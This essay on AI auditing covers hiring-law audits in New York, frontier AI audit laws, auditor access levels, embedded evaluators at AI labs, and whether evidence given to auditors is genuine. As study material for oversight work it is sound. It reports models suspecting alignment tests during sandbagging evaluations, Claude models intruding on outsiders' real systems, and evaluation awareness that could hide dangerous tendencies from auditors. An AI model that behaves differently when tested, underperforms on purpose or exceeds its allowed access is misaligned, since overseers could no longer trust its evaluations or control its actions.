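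The published reports looked suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report with two ratios under 0.8 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers were hiding bad results, and they note that this employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. But the disclosure model predicts this pattern when there are several innocent explanations for not posting a report.

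The penalties give employers little reason to publish a poor ratio. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. Publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected candidates' lawyers, and Wright and colleagues suggest that an employer's own lawyers may advise it to risk the fine. A fine is also unlikely, because enforcement depends on complaints. Job seekers rarely know enough to complain, and the researchers had heard of no complaints before publishing. The scheme relied on ordinary people for monitoring, as Olken's village meetings did.

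In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

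These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the law deterred employers. If an employer has been in violation for a whole year and a job seeker calls 311 to complain, the call has a one-in-four chance of reaching DCWP. If DCWP then notices one violation in 17 and imposes the maximum fine of $547,500, the expected penalty is about $8,000. This estimate is crude, since the 17 were only potential violations and people can complain in other ways. It also errs in the city's favour by assuming that somebody complains.

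In testimony, DCWP had warned that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration which passed the law had given it no new resources to fill the gap. After the Comptroller's review, it agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It has since become more forceful in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. These changes should make detection more likely, but employers still decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and better enforcement can only partly make up for that.

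### What the newer state laws require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of the largest developers, from 1 January 2028, to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of whether it follows the Act's rules. The duty covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A developer that meets both thresholds later has 90 days before the duty begins. A court can check computing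 power and revenue, so a developer will find it much harder to declare itself out of scope than a New York employer does.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Anyone who looked could therefore see that a report was missing, which is not true in New York. The Attorney General can also ask to see the report, but the developer's redactions still apply.

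An unwilling developer can still narrow what the audit checks. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, the most important of which is that it follow its own published safety framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework has to cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and protects unreleased models from theft, but the company chooses the thresholds. A framework that promises less is easier to audit. The Act limits this somewhat by requiring the company to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. The process can also be delayed, because the 30-day period for publication starts when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no separate deadline for the auditor to finish.

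The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company that skips the audit, breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an annual audit has an even chance of detecting a broken promise, the expected fine for a first violation is at most $500,000. The smallest company covered by the law takes in almost $10 million a week, so a few days' head start on a rival could be worth more than that. If the Act deters anyone, it will probably be through publicity, or because customers and insurers read the reports.

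California's main frontier law, SB 53, passed in September 2025 and covers similar companies, but it does not require an audit. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used none can comply by saying so. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither SB 53 nor New York State's RAISE Act requires annual audits, as Illinois does.

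SB 53 had a different aim, which was partly to produce information that later laws can build on. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting such laws into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify the claims. This is a reasonable approach to a technology that changes so fast, but verification depends on officials having the staff and skills, and DCWP's experience is not encouraging.

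Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws about AI auditors that California added in 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the coalition describes them, the laws regulate the supply of audits but don't require developers to buy one.

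Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797, also from 2026, directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license these organisations and to recommend legislation. The coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.

### The European code and the bills in Congress

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires annual independent audits of the largest online platforms. For advanced AI models, the EU relies on a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they meet their obligations under its AI Act.

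Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to having "independent external evaluators" test models that could pose risks on a very large scale. The commitment covers evaluating models, not auditing the company. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched early and properly for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. The second exemption allows for the scarcity of good evaluators, but an unwilling company could exploit it by writing a call that few evaluators would want to answer.

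A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025. It then has to show the European Commission in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements, which include testing its most powerful models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. Illinois has a stricter duty to admit outsiders, but its largest fine for a single violation is about a hundredth of that amount.

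In the United States, three federal bills would go further than most states have, but none had become law by early December 2026. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the independent auditors it would require might have little to check a company against except its own promises. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Both are closer to inspection than to private auditing. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

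The table compares the laws and the European code on the five conditions an audit needs. Neither the laws nor the code does much to ensure that the evidence is genuine. The closest provisions are a ban on false statements and protection for employees who report problems.

| Law or code | Participation | Access | Genuine evidence | Honest reporting | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Compulsory, but employers judge whether it applies | No right to examine the software maker's systems | No | Public summary of results | Fines for having no audit, none for a bad result |
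| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Yes, under the developer's security rules | Partly | Published with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no duty to follow the auditor's advice |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Partly | Developer's own account | Fines of up to $1 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Depends on future standards | Depends on future standards | Auditors have to register | No duty to act on an audit |
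| Virginia HB 797 | No, a study only | No | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Signatories only, with exceptions | Yes, for testing the model | Partly | Results go to EU officials | Large fines under the AI Act |

### Whether compulsory audits become box-ticking

Critics argue that compulsory audits teach organisations to satisfy an auditor instead of fixing problems. New York's Local Law 144 offers some support for this. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor quoted by SHRM, calls the law "absolutely toothless" because employers have so much discretion. Even employers that comply fully may learn little from their audits. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to merge data from different positions, and even different employers, before calculating the impact ratio.

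Merging results from different jobs can hide large disparities within each one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first job the tool selects 60 men and 30 women, and for the second it selects 30 men and 60 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, far below the 0.8 rule of thumb. When the two jobs are merged, the tool has selected 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1. An auditor who uses the merged figures can follow the guidance exactly and report no sign of bias.

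The best reply is that even superficial audits can change behaviour, while voluntary audits mostly miss the organisations with problems. The findings of Olken's auditors were largely about paperwork, which is close to what critics mean by box-ticking, but missing spending still fell by nearly a third. Officials had to decide how much to steal before they knew what the auditors would look at. Something similar may have happened on a small scale in New York, where one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city but still uses them elsewhere. The researchers think the law is most likely to help in this way, by making employers consider whether they need such tools. They add that nobody knows whether the human recruiters who replace a tool are any fairer.

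In the earlier illustration, 50 of 100 organisations had problems, and voluntary audits with no penalty for refusing made about one of those problems public. Suppose a law requires all 100 to be audited, but the audits are so shallow that they miss nine problems in ten. They would still uncover five problems, but 95 organisations would have clean reports, and 45 of those would have a problem. A clean report would therefore lower the chance of a problem only from 50% to about 47%. Shallow mandatory audits find more problems than voluntary ones, but they can be worse for anyone who takes their clean reports at face value.

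Much of the box-ticking in New York came from choices that lawmakers could have made differently. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by a tool's purpose, regardless of how the employer says it uses the tool. They also suggest a common public repository for reports and a minimum acceptable ratio, even a fairly arbitrary one. Illinois has done something close to the first by defining its law's scope with thresholds that others can check. It has no equivalent of the minimum ratio, since each developer still sets the safety thresholds that its auditor will apply.

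A minimum standard is harder to write for frontier AI than for hiring tools. Olken's engineers could dig up a road and measure the gravel, and an impact ratio is simple division. No comparable measurement shows whether a company has made its model safe enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Until that improves, lawmakers can require a developer to undergo an audit much more easily than they can specify the standard it must meet.

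## What the auditor is allowed to see

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", but what is necessary depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. An auditor can learn most of what they need to know about whether Larkfield's model answers as well in Spanish as in English by typing questions into it, but this wouldn't show whether Larkfield ignored a warning before a release.

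### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and read the outputs. Larkfield's auditor can use it to test whether the model helps with a break-in when a user splits the request into small steps. But the auditor can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that screens conversations. This matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

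White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it a little further on some examples, and then test it again. This can show whether the model still has a hacking ability that its safety training only hides. But the weights don't show whether Larkfield's managers knew about that ability when they approved the release.

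To find out what the managers knew, the auditor needs what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls outside-the-box access. It covers information around the model, such as training methods, source code, data, internal test results and documents, along with the staff who can explain them. An auditor with only this access could establish what the managers knew, but not whether the model now behaves as the documents describe, because checking that requires running the model.

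There are also many degrees of "grey-box" access, in which the auditor sees some of a model's inner workings. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that METR and Apollo Research have been able to read its models' reasoning traces, the records of their intermediate reasoning, since GPT-5. Apollo used them when it tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, which is all a black-box auditor would have seen. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the traces that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition.

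### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs. Some in the industry opposed giving auditors more access. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

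Their main objection is that a large model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to test. Suppose an auditor sends Larkfield's model 500 randomly chosen hacking requests and the model refuses them all. A model that complies with 0.6% of such requests would pass this test about one time in 20, since 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If users sent a million such requests a day, that model would help with about 6,000 of them. Attackers also search for wording that works rather than choosing at random, and a string of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms.

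White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. An auditor can use the model's gradients to calculate how a small change to the input would change the output, then move towards a failure step by step instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are more reliable at finding rare failures, and that a model which withstands them deserves more confidence than one that has only withstood black-box attacks.

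Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Even if the developer doesn't do this, the results depend heavily on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. Outside-the-box access helps because an auditor who has read the company's own test results can test what the company did not.

The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that deeper access allows substantially more scrutiny. Disclosure is hard to object to. The paper describes convincingly what auditors could do with deeper access, but it is mostly a review of techniques and doesn't measure how much that access adds compared with more time or a larger budget. Several of the researchers who wrote it also worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access.

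Practice has changed since 2024. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

### When more data or computing power can replace access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure what each resource is worth to an auditor. In their experiments a small neural network called a probe plays the auditor. They give it more or less of three resources:

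- Access (ℓ) is how far into the model the probe can see. At level 0 it sees only the output, at level 1 also the raw score behind the output, and at level 2 also the last hidden layer, which is the final stage of the model's internal computation. Each further level opens another layer, back towards the input.
- Data (n) is the number of queries the probe can make.
- Compute (p) is the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

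For each combination of the three, the researchers train probes of several designs and keep the best score. They then draw "level curves" joining the combinations that score equally well. Suppose a probe is as accurate with 100 queries and no inside access as with 40 queries and the raw scores. The researchers would then call access and data "fungible", because an auditor could accept less of one in return for more of the other. If extra access never changed the score, the auditor would have no reason to ask for it.

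Goyal and colleagues applied this method to three audit tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
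| Detect a lie | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to the first hidden layer opened |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

A model that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. The researchers rewarded or penalised this gap during training to produce models with a wide range of known gaps. They used 11 settings and trained 150 models at each.

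It makes sense that data mattered most here, because an average is hard to estimate from a few cases. If a model gives yes-or-no answers, approves about half of all applicants, and the auditor splits n queries evenly between the groups, the typical error in the estimated gap is about 1 divided by the square root of n. With four queries the error is 0.5, too large for the estimate to be useful. With 100 it is 0.1, and with 2,500 it is 0.02. An employer that wants to protect its hiring software could therefore reasonably offer an auditor more queries instead of letting the auditor inspect it.

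The second task is about a developer that cheats. The auditor submits one input, and the developer reports the model's answer to a different, more flattering one. Access was decisive here, and extra queries could not make up for its absence. A bare "approved" looks the same whichever applicant produced it, but the early hidden layers sit close to the input and probably keep more traces of it. (The auditor then has to know that the activations are genuine too.)

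In the third task, the probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies. Access to one hidden layer made a crucial difference, but access to more layers did not, while more data and compute helped modestly. When the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lie absent from the training data, deeper access did not always help, but larger probes still did. Earlier research is mixed. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team without them failed. In another, white-box lie detectors did only slightly better than black-box ones.

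These results refine the 2024 argument without overturning it. Black-box access can be enough to measure an average, but it is a poor way to catch a cheating developer. The exact trade-offs may not carry over to the largest models, since two of the three experiments used small classifiers, and a better probe might do more with the same resources. The framework also leaves out documents, logs and interviews, though the researchers say others could add them. Larkfield's auditor would need sources like these to find out what the managers knew, because it could not learn that from queries.

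An auditor also needs computing power to run the audited model, and probe size does not measure this need. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model attacked simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An auditor with access to all of a model's weights but little computing power could therefore badly underestimate what the model can do.

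### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much confidence the auditor's access justifies. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's own claims.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At Larkfield, such an auditor might report that the model withstood a set of attacks, assuming Larkfield supplied the version it sells.

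At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Larkfield's auditor could compare the tested version with the release records, ask who approved the launch, and look at models that only Larkfield's staff use. A clean report would then justify some confidence in the company as well as in one of its products.

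AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and early pilots. Until these levels are feasible, every AI auditor has to take something on trust, including evaluators who work in the company's offices.

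A longer visit does not automatically move an audit up a level, and even a thorough audit goes out of date. A company can change its model or the software around it quickly enough to make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance from time to time, return after major releases or incidents, and monitor fast-changing systems continuously.

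### The embedded evaluations of autumn 2026

Even after an incident as serious as the July attack on Hugging Face, outsiders could get little access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

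Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same attack to argue for giving evaluators the access of an employee. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and no test of the finished model can establish that.

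METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what Apollo asked for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

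OpenAI's four assessors have more specific assignments. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR is free to choose what to look for within that run. Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. It gives the public little assurance, though it may well be useful to OpenAI.

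The terms differ between the five arrangements, and several remain unclear.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing since October | Four months | Unclear | Unclear; two assessments planned | Six weeks from early December |
| Models | Through tools like those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected public and unreleased models and training versions | Model internals | Versions from one training run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
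| Documents | Through the same tools | Selected training data, test results and monitoring records | Unclear | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety cases |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk freely | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI has to know about others | Unclear | Unclear | None in the published terms |
| Internal messages | Unclear | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
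| Approval of evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | Narrow preset categories, no veto | Confidential material, but not a finding merely for being unfavourable | Confidential material | Confidential material | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | Unclear | Under OpenAI's general protocol | Under OpenAI's general protocol | Under OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI executives, then a board committee |

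The entries on Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use, are based on a statement to NPR by Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale.

An auditor may be allowed to see evidence but not to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely gave their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas three weeks earlier it had described a right to redact only narrow categories. The assessment may have had separate terms.

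Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a report on how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts who might have read it differently have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's report from early in the year shows that deep access doesn't always require heavy redaction. Except where that report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

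Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about that model. If, as Apollo argues, some of the most severe risks arise before a model's release, the public won't see the findings it most needs. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so at least someone outside management will see them.

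### How OpenAI's terms compare with its promise

Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce two months later, says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that. Transluce takes part in the programme and hopes for a larger role in it, so it had little reason to understate its access.

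Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to have real permission to talk to employees, who in Von Arx's view help outsiders find their blind spots. This seems the most important of the objections. A narrow scope works well when the evaluator already knows what to ask, and the lie-detection results suggest that an evaluator with a well-defined task may not need to see everything. But nobody can list in advance the documents that would reveal an unknown problem, which might come to light through a casual remark from an engineer or an old argument on Slack.

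Apollo's evaluators can talk to approved staff, but they can't freely publish what they are told. If an engineer tells them that a monitoring system was off for a week, they can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because the engineer may be mistaken, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and awkward statement out of a report when no other evidence exists. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

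Tomek Korbak, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired Korbak in the autumn, which may have influenced this judgement, but Korbak had also been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI answers that such work lacks standards and that the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It also told NPR that they can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI is right that the access is unusual. The assessors can see unreleased models, training records and raw reasoning, which few outside auditors could have hoped for in 2024. But employees do not normally need the company's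 permission to discuss work with a colleague, so the access is not employee-like in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because METR has too few staff and partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic announced the terms. By giving up the veto, Anthropic addressed some of the worry about publication, but only a law or a binding contract could address the worry about revocation. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, makes the milder criticism in the EconoTimes report that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

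### Why companies limit access, and what can be done about it

Companies have good reasons for some of these limits. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even black-box access to reconstruct features of a model, extract its training data and train cheaper imitations. An evaluator with the weights, or a thief who stole the evaluator's laptop, could do far more harm. A few extra people add little risk at a company with thousands of staff, but only if they follow the same security rules, which is a fair argument for company laptops and background checks.

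Trade secrets are a harder problem. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff can't forget what they learned at one company when they work at the other. Even a careful evaluator might reveal something by asking an unusually well-informed question. Companies accept a similar risk whenever an employee leaves for a rival, but they have less reason to accept it from an outsider.

Privacy protects people other than the company. Patients who typed their symptoms into Larkfield's model did not agree to let an auditor read them. Legal privilege also has a proper purpose, but a company could abuse it by having its lawyers run every awkward internal investigation and then declaring the results confidential.

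OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). If Transluce found a reliable way round a safeguard and published it immediately, attackers could use it. A delay solves this, but it needs a fixed end date, because an open-ended delay would let a company postpone bad news indefinitely.

On-site work addresses much of the security risk because the evaluator uses the company's machines and the weights never leave the building. Casper and colleagues describe a technical version, de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy it. But working on the company's equipment can slow evaluators down or keep them from using their own tools. Transluce has negotiated the right to use some of its own tools and tests.

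Access can start small and expand in stages. Transluce's pilot covers a handful of models for six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access. The company learns whether it can trust the evaluators before it shows them more. But the prospect of a second stage can lead evaluators to soften their first report, as Bak-Coleman warned. Access can also differ within a team. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary.

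The easiest remedy is for evaluators to publish which requests the company refused. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Suppose OpenAI grants 18 of 20 requests and both refusals concern the same alignment test. Readers would know where to be cautious, and a legislator would know what to ask, even though they would not learn what, if anything, was wrong with the test. OpenAI would also have a reason to refuse less often. However, the list can include only what Transluce thought to request, and an evaluator who can't talk to staff or read their messages will think of fewer things to ask for.

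## Whether the evidence is genuine

Suppose Larkfield gives its auditor the model's weights, the test results, the release records and a desk in the office. The auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if what they see differs from what happens when nobody is checking. In September, after the leading AI companies had promised to admit outside evaluators, Brookings asked how to ensure that the results would be useful. Before treating a file as evidence, the auditor needs some reason to believe that it is complete and unaltered, and that it describes the system people actually use.

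### Evidence the organisation selects

An organisation can mislead an auditor without forging anything. Suppose Larkfield's model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. If the engineers run the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A file containing only a successful run would be accurate, but the auditor would learn almost nothing from it without knowing about the other nine.

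Selection can also be accidental. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing material for an outside reader seems to have improved the evidence, but an auditor who sampled randomly from the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found the fourth incident, because it was not among them.

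An organisation may also be wrong about its own safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. Anyone who asked about the filter during those months would probably have received a sincere but false answer.

### Records altered or written afterwards

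Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, could not confirm that €1.9 billion of its cash existed. According to documents, the money was in two Philippine banks, but both banks said the documents were false. Auditors can guard against false documents by asking the bank directly instead of relying on papers from the client. For an AI developer that rents its computing power, the closest equivalent might be the supplier's bills, which could confirm roughly when a model was trained and how large the training run was. They would not show whether anyone had changed a safety test result.

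A record written late can mislead even if its writer is honest. Suppose Larkfield releases a model in March after a short conversation in a corridor, and a manager writes up the decision in June because an auditor is coming. By then the manager knows that the launch went well, and may forget that one engineer had doubts. Late records are probably common, and an auditor's only alternative may be no record at all. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once.

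### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about half a million diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, with software that detected the official emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but the software weakened them in normal driving, and the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

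Regulators could test a car in their own laboratory and measure everything that came out of the exhaust, so lack of access was not the main problem. Every manufacturer faced the same published test, which made the results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions without seeing the cars' software. In 2013 they fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in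 September 2015, when regulators would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

An AI company could show its auditor a version with stricter filters than customers get. It could also cause a mismatch innocently by updating the model a week after the audit. One simple check is to compare digital fingerprints of the model's weights. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprints match, the auditor tested the same weights that the company is running. But the same weights can behave differently with different filters or instructions. Comparing fingerprints would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating either, because the cars it sold contained the same software as the cars that regulators tested.

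Comparing emissions in the laboratory with emissions on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating. Larkfield's auditor could similarly compare the model's answers during the audit with records of its answers to real customers. The result would be less conclusive, because customers and auditors ask different questions and there is no single quantity to compare, as there was with nitrogen oxides.

### Models that recognise a test

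Volkswagen's engineers made their cars behave differently in tests, but an AI model may do this without its developer intending it. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its responses. A model that has this ability and can also deceive might look harmless in every evaluation but act differently in real use.

A clean result could be weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose that, before testing, an auditor sees a 10% chance that Larkfield's model has a dangerous tendency. Suppose also that a model with the tendency reveals it in 90% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does, while a safe model always passes.

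| Share of tests that a dangerous model recognises | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | About 1% |
| 50% | 55% | About 6% |
| 90% | 91% | About 9% |

In the last row, the auditor has run a good test and learned hardly anything.

However, a model that suspects it is being tested is not necessarily hiding how it would otherwise behave. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in Apollo's tests despite its apparent suspicions, and it might have given an ordinary user the same answers. Developers also don't know how common evaluation awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes.

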